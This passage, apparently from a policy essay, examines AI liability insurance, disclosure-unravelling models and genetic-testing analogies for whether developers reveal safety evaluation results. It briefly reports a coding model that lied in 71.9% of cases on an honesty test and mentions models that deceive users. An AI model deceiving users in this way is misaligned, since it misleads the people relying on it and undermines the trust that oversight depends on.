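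A mutual owned by AI developers wouldn't remove private information. Its members would be competitors and might not want each other's engineers to read their test results. If membership were voluntary, the safest developer would have the least reason to join, because it would expect to pay for the others' accidents. It would have to be a member if the law required insurance and no other insurer sold enough to meet the requirement.

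*Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) also proposes compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, combined with strict liability for some harms, so victims of those harms wouldn't have to prove the developer was careless. For catastrophes too large to insure, it proposes expanding punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation. Three of the paper's seven authors worked for a Japanese insurer or its research lab.

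Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million. The release also creates a 1 in 20 chance of a smaller accident that would reveal the same danger. If a court added $2 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer's expected payment would rise by $100 million. The developer would then have to take the disaster into account when deciding whether to release the model, even though it could not pay for the disaster itself.

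### Should the state cover the largest losses?

Two billion dollars would cover only a fraction of the losses in a catastrophe. Trout notes that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost about $10 billion. If private cover runs out, victims bear the remaining loss unless the state acts as insurer of last resort. Trout argues that the state already has this role in practice, because it can't convincingly promise to refuse help after a disaster. Developers may be counting on the state to help.

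An explicit backstop would at least let the government ask for something in return, such as fees or safety measures. Fees under Price-Anderson raised modest revenue. A backstop could also keep insurers in the market. After insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001, many restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Construction projects stalled because banks often required the cover for loans, and the federal government had to intervene.

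But a backstop creates moral hazard too. If it pays everything above $2 billion, a $300 billion disaster costs the developer and its insurer no more than a $3 billion one. Trout thinks a high enough threshold would limit this problem, because developers and insurers probably wouldn't take much more care to avoid an even larger loss. That may not be true if the worst disasters need different precautions from smaller losses. For example, safeguards that stop a model from helping to make biological weapons don't prevent faulty payments.

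Allen's paper for CSIS proposes four interventions to build up the AI insurance market and so speed up AI adoption. A federal backstop would need independent checks on developers, because without them the government would know no more about a developer's risk than insurers do now. A backstop that charged every developer the same fee would reward carelessness, just as a uniform premium does.

### The main objections

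Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied the failures of cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could tell one developer's risk from another's. Trout accepts that this would be hard, but thinks insurers could still base premiums on things they can easily see, such as the size of a developer's business and the industries that use its models. A developer that expanded quickly would pay more, which would discourage reckless growth. But two developers of the same size would pay the same even if only one tested its models properly. To encourage care, the insurer would have to require particular safeguards before selling a policy.

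Insurers might also lobby for weaker liability laws, which would reduce their claims. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby too, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. But he admits that a single insurer for the whole industry could have a reason to keep safety standards low. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so if one developer became safer, the others could look negligent. Strict liability would remove this problem because developers would have to pay for harm however careful they had been.

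Another worry is that private insurers would take over work that governments should learn to do themselves. Trout takes this seriously but points out that private rules sometimes lead to public ones. Car insurers, for example, lobbied for laws requiring airbags.

Amodei's proposals for legislation rely on direct regulation rather than liability or insurance. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in developers, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Leaving out insurance doesn't mean he opposes making it compulsory. Evaluators with good access could also give insurers some of the information they lack.

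The small number of developers is a harder problem. Suppose five developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a $5 billion loss. A mutual that charged each of them the fair price of $50 million a year would collect $250 million a year, so it would need 20 years to save enough for one loss. The chance of a loss in the first ten years is about 40%. The members could instead agree to pay $1 billion each after a disaster, but the developer responsible might be bankrupt by then, leaving the other four to pay $1.25 billion each. To match the $15 billion that nuclear operators can raise through retrospective premiums, each of the five would have to promise $3 billion.

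### Could developers buy insurance before they test?

In 1994 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that people insure themselves against a bad genetic result before they take the test. The policy would cover the resulting increase in their premiums. Insurers could then use the result to set fair prices without leaving anyone worse off for having bad genes.

Suppose a bad genetic test result adds $100,000 to the cost of someone's insurance over their lifetime. A person with a 1 in 1,000 chance of that result could insure against it for about $100. The child of a Huntington's patient would have to pay about $50,000, because the family history already implies a 50% chance. The insurance is cheap only for people who don't already have strong evidence of a high risk. Tabarrok wanted to require people to buy it before being tested, since otherwise they could test in secret and buy it only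 if the result was bad.

A developer could buy similar cover before it trained a model. Suppose its yearly liability insurance will cost $5 million if the model does well in tests and $25 million if the tests find a serious danger. If the developer and the insurer both put the chance of such a finding at 10%, a policy that pays the extra $20 million should cost about $2 million. The developer could then show its liability insurer a bad result without worrying about the higher premium.

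Unlike someone taking a genetic test, the developer could make a bad result more likely after buying the policy, for example by spending less on safety training. It might also design and grade the tests that decide whether the policy pays. And it would know more than the insurer from the start, because it would have seen how earlier and smaller models behaved.

A better policy might pay part of the cost of cancelling a model that failed independent tests. This would reduce the pressure on a developer that has spent heavily on training to release the model despite worrying results. The developer would still have to bear a large share of the loss, or it would have less reason to train the model carefully. The developer might also insure only the training runs it expected to go badly, so the insurer would need to cover all of a year's runs under one contract, signed before the first began.

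## Will developers reveal evaluation results unless the law makes them?

Developers will reveal some evaluation results voluntarily, but probably not all the ones insurers and regulators most need. In theory, firms with good results publish them to stand out, readers conclude that the silent firms did worse, and almost every firm eventually publishes. Economists call this disclosure unravelling. It depends on three conditions that often don't hold for AI models: readers must know that a result exists, be able to compare it with others, and draw the right conclusion when a firm doesn't publish.

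### Why silence should look like bad news

Suppose every AI model has a safety score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its model's score and can publish it or keep it private. Developers can't lie, publishing is free, and customers pay more for a model they think is safer.

If nobody publishes, customers assume every model scores 50. Developers with scores above 50 can then charge more by publishing. Customers realize the remaining scores lie between 0 and 50 and average 25, so developers above 25 publish too. The average among developers that still haven't published falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on. Only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing, and by then customers can guess its score.

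Voluntary disclosure can work even with a single seller. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose boxes hold between zero and 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, a sensible buyer expects exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the buyer expects an empty box. A law against lying would therefore be enough to bring out the truth, without a duty to disclose.

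*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches a similar result and suggests that it could apply to a regulated firm trying to persuade its regulator. The regulator's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any information the firm withholds is very unfavourable. But this result requires the regulator to notice when something is missing. If a developer runs 40 tests and publishes 30, a regulator who thinks there were only 30 has no reason to be suspicious.

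### What if a firm may have no result?

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts even when publishing it wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings. He argued that outsiders may not know whether the manager has any information, so a firm that withholds bad news can look like a firm with no news.

Suppose 30 of every 100 developers have no safety score and can't prove that they have none. Customers' best guess for those models is 50. The other 70 developers have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. If those with scores below 50 stay silent, the silent group contains 30 models averaging 50 and 35 models averaging 25, which average 36.5 overall. Developers with scores between 36.5 and 50 now prefer to publish. When they do, the silent group's average falls only to 35.4, and developers with scores below that still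 prefer to stay silent.

To find the stopping point exactly, let T be the score at which a developer gains nothing either way. It must equal the average score customers expect from a silent developer:

T = [0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × (T/100) × (T/2)] ÷ [0.3 + 0.7 × (T/100)]

The numerator adds up the scores of the silent models, and the denominator is their share of all models. Rearranging gives 0.0035T² + 0.3T − 15 = 0, so T is about 35.4. A developer with a score of 5 gets the same price as one with a score of 35. Developers without a score get too low a price, because customers treat their models as if they scored about 35, when they average 50.

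For evenly spread scores, the formula simplifies to T = 100√p ÷ (1 + √p), where p is the share of developers with no result. Even a small share hides quite a lot:

| Developers with no result | Scores that stay hidden | Developers that stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Below 9 | 10% |
| 10% | Below 24 | 32% |
| 30% | Below 35 | 55% |
| 60% | Below 44 | 77% |

*Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) found that firms disclose only part of what they know when investors can't tell whether a silent firm has no information or is withholding bad news.

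These calculations treat the share of untested models as fixed, although developers can choose whether to test. How well the calculations apply to AI depends on the test. Outsiders know that the largest developers test their main models for hacking ability, so a missing hacking result should look suspicious. They know much less about whether a developer has tested a minor update, an expensive version of an existing model or an agent built on top of it.

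### Costs and tests that nobody can compare

Publishing can also be expensive. The developer may have to pay an outside laboratory to check the result, or give away something useful to competitors. If everyone has a score and publishing costs the equivalent of 10 points, a developer with a score of T compares T − 10 with the average score of those who stay silent, which is T/2. The two are equal at T = 20, so developers with scores below 20 don't publish. In general the cut-off is twice the cost, so nobody publishes if the cost is 50 points or more. Smith notes in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that this model is commonly criticised for assuming the same cost however good or bad the news is. In AI safety, publishing may well be most damaging when the results are worst, because details of an unfixed flaw could help attackers.

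*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists several other conditions for disclosure unravelling. One is that buyers agree on what counts as good. They may disagree about a hacking test, because a security company might want a model that is very good at finding software flaws, while an insurer might prefer one that isn't. Another condition is that disclosure doesn't put buyers off the product altogether. Cigarette makers had little interest in publishing the long-term harm of smoking, even if their own brand was less harmful than others. A developer whose model rarely deceives its users might be similarly reluctant to publish that result, because it would remind them that AI models can deceive.

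A seller with a good score may also withhold it to avoid having to publish the next one. This could matter for AI developers, who release new models every few months and can't be sure that each will do better than the last.

Even published scores may be hard to compare, because one developer might report a 2% failure rate on an easy test and another an 8% rate on a hard one. Developers can also choose which results to report. Suppose a model's true score is 40, but each test can be off by up to 20 points in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. A developer that runs ten such tests and publishes only the best result will report about 56 on average, even if everything in its report is true.

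### Do readers notice what is missing?

Disclosure unravelling also fails if readers don't think much about why someone stays silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guesses were high. In theory, senders should reveal every number except perhaps 1.

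Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Those who expected receivers to guess higher when shown no number withheld more, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough about hidden numbers. If senders hide every 1 and 2, for example, the hidden numbers average 1.5. But if receivers guess 2.5 when they see nothing, a sender with a 2 benefits from hiding it.

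In the example with safety scores, suppose half of all customers assume that a silent developer has an average score of 50, while the other half correctly infer the average score of silent developers. If the price reflects the average of the two views, developers scoring below 33 stay silent, even though every developer has a score and can publish it for free.

Jin and colleagues found this excessive trust when receivers didn't get repeated feedback. An insurer that covers routine AI mistakes will get that feedback from claims, but a regulator worried about a catastrophe may get none before one happens. Professional readers are probably also more suspicious than students in a laboratory, although cyber insurers' short application forms suggest that professionals don't always check for missing information.

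### Can volunteered genetic results expose people who stay silent?

Genetic law shows how one person's disclosure can affect others. Suppose 100 people who each have a parent with Huntington's disease apply for life insurance, and the insurer knows about the parent. Without test results, each applicant has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation. Ten have taken the test, and five of them learned they don't carry it. If those five volunteer their results, the remaining 95 include the five known carriers and about 45 carriers among the 90 who never tested. The risk in that group rises only slightly, from 50% to 53%.

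Now suppose 80 have taken the test. The 40 with good results disclose them, leaving 40 people who know they are carriers and 20 untested people, of whom about ten are carriers. The silent group's risk is now 83%, so an untested applicant could end up paying almost as much as a known carrier. As in Dye's model, people with bad results can hide among the untested, but only while enough people remain untested.

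Australia's 2026 act lets applicants volunteer good results with written consent, but it also tries to protect those who don't. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the applicant, their doctor or their agent must have provided the result knowingly, and the insurer must not have solicited it, including by offering an incentive. An insurer that advertised a discount for good results would therefore risk breaking the law. Since the insurer can't ask whether someone has taken a test, it can't tell which silent applicants are hiding a result. Withholding a result also doesn't breach an applicant's duty of disclosure, so the insurer can't refuse a later claim because of it.

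These rules protect individuals better than they protect people with a Huntington's parent as a group. If those with good test results pay the normal price, the rest will have higher claims on average. Insurers can still see family history, so they could probably charge the rest more. The increase would be small for now because so few people take the test.

No similar law protects an AI developer that withholds its evaluation results, so an insurer can charge it more for refusing to show them. If disclosure unravelling fails in AI, it fails for some other reason.

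### How much do AI companies publish?

AI companies publish a lot about their models, but by one measure they have become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build, test and distribute their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Among companies scored in both years, Meta fell by 29 points, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6 and Anthropic by 5.

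Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the researchers rewrote many of the questions and added companies that hadn't taken part before. But some companies had clearly stopped publishing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. However, many of the index's questions are about training data, energy use and other subjects that have little to do with safety tests.

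Companies disclosed more about evaluations than about some other subjects, but their reports often lacked the details readers would need to check the results. They usually described their methods too briefly for outsiders to repeat the tests, and only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell whether a model solved the problems or had been trained on the answers.

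The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a very high one. If disclosure were unravelling, the leaders would probably keep publishing more to stand out from one another. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, perhaps because business customers ask harder questions. But three companies are too few to prove that, and companies that prepared their own reports for the index also scored higher.

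The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety in more detail. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies using evidence up to early June 2026. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a B−, and the other six received a D+ or lower. For risk assessment, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F, and the institute found little of substance to assess. Graders who fail a company for lack of evidence treat silence much as Milgrom's skeptical regulator would.

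The experts also found that none of the leading companies had run human uplift trials on the models in the index. These trials test whether people do better at a dangerous task, such as planning a biological attack, with the model's help than without it. Almost none of the companies had arranged a truly independent review of their safety evaluations. Even the good grades depend partly on the companies' official reports, which the institute had to assume were truthful.

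Developers disclose even less about AI agents. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index in which only four of 13 agents with very high autonomy had any published safety evaluations. A report on the underlying model isn't enough, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. An insurer covering a business that uses the agent would want tests of the whole system.

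Developers may be sharing some information with outsiders privately. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. This could help regulators that receive the results, but not insurers or customers who have no access to them.

### Late, missing and selective reports

Companies do not always do what they promise. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies for managing severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies by December 2025.

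Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the report that normally describes a model's safety tests. Google had pledged at the White House in 2023 to publish reports for all major new models (Fortune, 2025). It published the card in April, after customers had been using the model for weeks. That month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

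In other cases, the company published a report on a related model instead. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but only Thinking had a system card, another name for this kind of report. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a forum post, argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world at several dangerous tasks. It adds that OpenAI's Pro models had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro. The title overstates the evidence, because OpenAI may have tested Pro without publishing the results. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it had, which is the situation in Dye's model.

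In a February 2026 case, Google confirmed that it had unpublished evaluation results. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that an updated version of Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's policy called for new evaluations after a large improvement in performance. When the Midas Project, a group that monitors companies' safety promises, asked about these evaluations, Google first said that the tests of the earlier model applied. It then said that additional tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

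A skeptical reader would give Google no credit for tests it mentioned but didn't publish. But customers could use the model while the results were unpublished, and their opinion of Google's silence didn't get them the results.

### Why would a company publish a bad result?

Companies sometimes publish results that make them look bad. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1 and reported that the model had lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Publishing the figure let outsiders see the conflict with xAI's rule, but it didn't stop the release.

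The Future of Life Institute's experts credited Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. OpenAI was the only company in the institute's index to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It admitted that the tests finished only after employees had been using the model widely for some time. The institute then urged OpenAI to evaluate a model's risks before broad internal use. Companies that disclosed nothing on the subject avoided such specific criticism, although OpenAI still ranked first for risk assessment overall.

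Smith argues that managers may disclose bad news because they want a reputation for honesty, fear a lawsuit if they wait, or care more about future sales than today's share price. All three reasons could apply to AI developers. A developer that has admitted past problems may find it easier to convince an insurer that its latest model is safe. It may also expect employees, journalists or outside testers to reveal a problem anyway, so it loses little by disclosing the problem first.

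Disclosing some apparently bad results can help a developer attract customers. When a developer announces that its model might be dangerously good at hacking, it also tells customers that the model is very capable. Poor safeguards have no such appeal, so companies' openness about dangerous capabilities is weak evidence that they would be equally open about poor safeguards.

Developers find it harder to admit a bad result when it has expensive consequences. Anthropic's safety policy used to require a pause if a model reached certain capabilities before the company had adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. This may make it easier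 for the company to report a dangerous capability, but readers of such a report can no longer assume that Anthropic will pause.

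## Do disclosure rules discourage testing?

People who must disclose test results have less reason to take tests, especially if they can do nothing about a bad result. Evidence from genetic testing supports this, although far more people worry about the effect on their insurance than decline a test because of it. AI developers have a stronger reason to test than most patients, because they need the results to build their products. A disclosure rule is most likely to discourage tests for rare and serious hazards, because a good result would bring a developer little benefit compared with the harm a bad one could do.

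### How can information be worth less than nothing?

Suppose a woman is equally likely to be a low risk, with a fair premium of $2,000 a year, or a high risk, with a fair premium of $8,000. Neither she nor her insurer knows which, so she pays $5,000. A free test would tell her. If she has to disclose the result, taking the test will change her premium to either $2,000 or $8,000. The average is still $5,000, but she would be giving up a known premium for a gamble. Someone who dislikes risk, as most people who buy insurance do, will refuse the test.

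Suppose she has $12,000 to cover the premium and everything else, and her satisfaction rises with the square root of what is left after the premium. Without the test, she has $7,000 left. With it, she has an even chance of $10,000 or $4,000, which is as good to her as a certain $6,660. The test therefore makes her about $340 worse off, even though it is free and perfectly accurate.

Revealing information about a risk can make it uninsurable, an idea economists often trace to Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971). If everyone in a town learned tonight whose house would burn down tomorrow, and nobody could prevent the fire, no insurer would cover that house. The owners would have done better to insure before anyone knew.

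Now suppose the woman can hide a bad result. A good result cuts her premium to $2,000. After a bad one she says nothing and pays $5,000, like everyone who hasn't tested. Testing can't raise her premium, and on average it saves her $1,500. But she has to hide that she took the test, or the insurer will guess why she isn't showing the result. Doherty and Thistle (1996), in *Adverse selection with endogenous information in insurance markets*, found that whether information is worth having depends on whether insurers can observe that the customer has it.

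Her saving comes at other people's expense. As in the earlier Huntington's example, each person who reveals a good result raises the average risk of those who stay silent, and so raises their premium. That makes testing even more attractive to those who haven't done it. If everybody tests, only high-risk people stay silent and pay $8,000, and everyone has faced the gamble that the woman refused under the disclosure rule.

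The test can be worthwhile even with disclosure if she can act on a bad result. Say a precaution costing $1,000 a year reduces the fair premium for a high risk to $3,000. She then pays $2,000 after a good result and $4,000 in total after a bad one. Both are less than $5,000, so she will test however cautious she is.

That assumes she can take the precaution only after a test, perhaps because doctors offer it only to known carriers. If untested people could take it too, she could skip the test and pay $3,500 for certain (an average premium of $2,500, plus $1,000 for the precaution). The test would save her only $500 on average, because she wouldn't need the precaution if she turned out to be low risk. A very cautious person might still refuse the test.

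It also assumes that the insurer gives her credit for the precaution. *Should Australia Ban the Use of Genetic Test Results in Life Insurance?* (Tiller, Otlowski and Lacaze, 2017) describes a man with a gene variant that raises the risk of bowel cancer. He had extra colonoscopies to bring his risk back to average, but his insurer refused him cancer cover until he complained to the Human Rights Commission. If the woman's insurer ignored her precaution, a bad result would cost her $9,000, and only the benefit to her health could justify the test.

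### Which rules encourage people to test?

The table applies the four types of genetic rule to the woman's choice, assuming that she can't act on a bad result.

| Rule | Premium after a good result | Premium after a bad result | Premium without a test | Does she take a free test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | $2,000 | $8,000 | None, if the insurer insists on a test | Yes, if she wants insurance |
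| Duty to disclose | $2,000 | $8,000 | $5,000 | No |
| Consent | $2,000 | $5,000 or more | $5,000 or more | Yes |
| Full ban | $5,000 or more | $5,000 or more | $5,000 or more | Yes, to decide how much cover to buy |

The last row follows Hoy and Polborn (1998), *The Value of Genetic Information in the Life Insurance Market*. They assumed that people can buy as much life insurance as they like and that insurers charge everyone the same price per dollar of cover. They proved that a person will always take a free test if the result stays private, because knowing the result helps her choose the right amount of cover.

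More surprisingly, they found that private testing can sometimes make everybody better off. Suppose only high risks buy insurance, at $8,000. Another group of the same size doesn't know its risk. Its members have an average fair premium of $4,000 and will pay up to 1.4 times the fair price, or $5,600, so they don't buy. They then learn from tests that half of them have a fair premium of $2,000 and half $6,000. Those at $6,000 will now pay up to $8,400, so they buy. Because they are safer than the existing customers, the premium falls to about $7,300.

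Barigozzi and Henriet (2008), in *Genetic Information*, compared all four rules in a health insurance market where early detection limits the harm from a disease. A duty to disclose was at least as good as the others, and a full ban was the worst. Under a duty to disclose, people test only if the medical benefit outweighs the risk of a higher premium, while under the other rules they also take tests with no medical use. Under a ban, insurers can still sort customers by offering a choice of policies, and low-risk customers get only partial cover. Peter, Richter and Thistle (2017), in *Endogenous information, adverse selection, and prevention*, also ranked a duty to disclose first and a ban last, in a market where insurers can't observe people's precautions.

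These rankings take the point of view of someone who hasn't yet seen her test result, so they are little comfort to someone who already has a bad one. They also depend on how insurers behave. Bardey, De Donder and Mantilla (2017), in *How is the Trade-off between Adverse Selection and Discrimination Risk Affected by ...*, cite earlier work that found no recorded case of an insurer imposing a deductible on customers for not providing genetic results. They think it more realistic to assume that insurers charge everyone who doesn't provide results the same price. *Genetic Testing and Genetic Discrimination* shows that if some but not all high-risk people stop buying because cover has become too expensive, a ban can't be ranked against the other rules.

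Bardey and colleagues tested the incentives on 67 economics students in Toulouse. Each student had €36 and a sealed envelope containing a green card (low risk) or a red card (high risk). Opening the envelope represented taking a genetic test. Nearly all students chose to open it when the test was cheap and they could hide a red card, but at most 7.5% did when they had to disclose the card.

Fear of a bad result explains less of that difference than it seems to. Under the disclosure rule, a student who left the envelope sealed kept €24 for certain. A student who opened it ended up with €31.20 or €16.40, an average of €23.80, even when the test was cheapest. So a student who didn't mind risk would also have left it sealed. The experiment shows that people respond to the incentives, but we can't infer from it how many would refuse a test that might save their life.

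### Do people actually refuse genetic tests?

The best evidence of people refusing genetic tests comes from an unplanned change in what a bowel cancer study in Victoria, Australia, told its participants. The study had found families with mutations that greatly raise the risk of the disease, and it offered their members free counselling and testing. Carriers benefit greatly from knowing, because regular screening cuts their risk of bowel cancer by 56%. Until August 2003 the researchers didn't mention insurance. Then they realized that participants might have to tell insurers their results, and they began warning participants about this.

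Keogh, van Vliet and colleagues compared decisions before and after the warning in *Is uptake of genetic testing for colorectal cancer influenced by knowledge of insurance implications?* (2009). Before the warning, 9 of 47 people (19%) declined to get their results. Afterwards, 29 of 59 (49%) did. Adjusted for age, medical history and other differences, the odds of declining were about four times as high with the warning as without it (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 12.5).

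Besides adding the warning, the researchers let people opt out of receiving the letter that offered a result, because they were concerned that even the letter might count as something to disclose. Excluding the eleven people who opted out, 18 of the remaining 48 declined (38%), still twice the earlier rate. That comparison probably understates the effect, because it excludes some of the people whom the warning worried most. But the groups are small and the warning wasn't randomly assigned, and Keogh and colleagues don't claim to have proved that it caused the refusals.

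Miller and Tucker (2015), in *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine and Genetic Testing*, used differences between US state privacy laws to study testing for cancer risks. Laws that gave people control over who else could see their results encouraged testing. According to the published version, rules that required notifying people of the privacy risks discouraged it.

In surveys, many more people worry about insurance than refuse a genetic test because of it. Keogh and colleagues cite a study of 300 Jewish Australians who were asked about a test for a variant that slightly raises the risk of bowel cancer. More than half (54%) were concerned that insurers might discriminate against them, but 94% said they would take the test. In Denmark, where insurers may not ask about genetic risk, health professionals said that insurance worries came up in more than 5% of consultations and stopped a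 test in about 1 case in 200, according to *Study protocol*. These figures leave out anyone who was too worried to see a doctor.

A-GLIMMER, the project that monitored Australia's 2019 moratorium, found in *Community concerns about genetic discrimination in life insurance persist in Australia* that insurance worries had affected the testing decisions of 7 of the 14 untested people who answered the question. One man wrote that "at the moment it is better to be in the dark." Fourteen people are too few to show how common this is, and 89% of the survey's respondents had already taken a test. Most respondents had not heard of the moratorium, so it could hardly have reassured them. Of the 54 who had heard of it, 42 said that it had no influence on whether they tested.

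Some people can avoid the problem by buying insurance before they take a test. Tiller and colleagues report that Australian genetics professionals commonly advised clients to do this with life cover. An Australian life policy didn't require customers to report later changes in their health, so a bad result after purchase couldn't raise the premium. For these people, the disclosure rule delayed testing without necessarily preventing it. But an industry standard then let insurers ask applicants whether they were considering a test, which made the advice harder to follow.

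Few people at risk of Huntington's disease take the test, but this is weak evidence that disclosure rules discourage testing. The disease has no cure, so many would refuse the test even if insurance didn't exist. Rensink, Schermer and Bolt (2026), in *Personalized health predictions challenge existing insurance frameworks*, add that many at-risk people in the Netherlands fear that a bad result could stop them getting a mortgage, even though this may not be true. If that fear comes from misunderstanding the law, changing the law won't remove it.

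The bowel cancer study is more relevant to AI, because a developer can usually do something about a bad result.

### What does a developer risk by looking?

A developer that finds a hazard may have to report it, delay the release and explain in court why it didn't act sooner. Suppose a developer could spend $1 million to test a new model for a rare but dangerous behaviour, and thinks there is a 20% chance the model has it. Fixing the behaviour would cost $10 million, mostly through delay. Leaving it unfixed would cause $60 million of harm. The developer expects to pay only $25 million of that, because many victims won't be able to trace their losses to the model.

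The test costs $3 million on average, including the 20% chance of paying for a fix. Skipping it costs an average of $5 million in damages, so the developer tests. Suppose a new law then requires developers to report any hazard they find. A report would cost this developer another $15 million through investigations, bad publicity and lawsuits over its older models. That raises the average cost of testing to $6 million, which is more than the cost of skipping it, so the developer doesn't test, even though the test would have prevented an average of $12 million of harm.

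This developer has reason to avoid the test even if it doesn't mind risk, because it gains almost nothing from a clean result if its customers already assume the model is safe. The woman in the insurance example, by contrast, stood to gain as much from good news as she could lose from bad news. An insurer could give the developer something to gain by cutting the premium after a clean test.

The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed a seller's version of this choice in 1994. A seller who doesn't have to disclose what he finds has a strong reason to investigate his product, because he can advertise good news and withhold bad news. A duty to disclose stops him from withholding bad news, so he investigates less. Shavell thought this was sometimes better, because some information changes only the price and doesn't help anyone use the product better, so money spent on finding it is wasted.

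In 2012 Shavell and Mitchell Polinsky extended the analysis to dangerous products. They found that a duty to disclose lets customers act on what firms already know. But firms learn more about their products when they are allowed to stay silent, and this can outweigh the benefit of disclosure. The same trade-off exists if firms are liable only for negligence. If they have to pay for all the harm they cause, the disclosure rule makes no difference, because a firm gains nothing by hiding a risk it will pay for anyway.

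In the example, a developer that had to pay the full $60 million would face an average of $12 million in damages if it skipped the test, so it would test even with the reporting duty. But the threat of damages has this effect only if the developer has the money to pay and the victims can prove what caused their losses, and neither is certain in a large AI disaster.

Negligence cases often depend on what a company knew. A developer that found a hazard and released the model anyway looks worse in court than one that never tested for it, and in many American states a jury can add punitive damages for consciously ignoring a danger.

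### Can lawyers keep the results secret?

A company can also investigate and then try to keep the findings out of court. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, and American law protects many documents prepared for a lawsuit. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, examines the effects of these protections through interviews with more than sixty people who help companies respond to cyberattacks.

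A company that suffers a cyberattack often calls a lawyer early, and the lawyer hires the technical investigators in the hope that privilege will cover their work. Schwarcz and his co-authors found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited who inside the company could see the findings, and sometimes asked for no written report at all. Insurers also had trouble getting the findings. Companies still investigated, but the threat of a lawsuit made their investigations less useful to the people who had to prevent the next attack.

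An AI developer could have its lawyers commission safety tests in the same way, but routine tests would be hard to keep private. In 2020 an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. Developers test every major model before release for ordinary business reasons, so a court could apply the same reasoning to those tests. An investigation after an accident, when lawsuits are likely, would be easier to keep private.

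### How could the law keep developers testing?

Lawmakers can change the developer's calculation without giving up on disclosure. The table continues the example above.

| Rule | Average cost of testing | Average cost of not testing | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | $3m | $5m | Yes |
| Duty to report | $6m | $5m | No |
| Duty to report, with protection that cuts the cost of a report to $5m | $4m | $5m | Yes |
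| Duty to report, with $40m in damages if a reasonable test would have found the hazard | $6m | $8m | Yes |

The simplest reply to Shavell's argument is to require the test as well as the report. Regulators won't approve a drug without clinical trials, so drug companies can't avoid learning about side effects by skipping the trials. Some AI laws already require certain evaluations. But a developer that fears the results can still use inexperienced testers or stop early. The law therefore also has to specify how thorough the test must be, though it can't list hazards that nobody has thought of yet.

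Courts can also hold a company responsible for what it should have known, which makes ignorance a weaker defence. But it is hard to decide which tests a careful developer would have run. If no developer runs a certain test, a court may conclude that skipping it was normal. Public benchmarks and developers' own published safety policies make that conclusion harder to defend.

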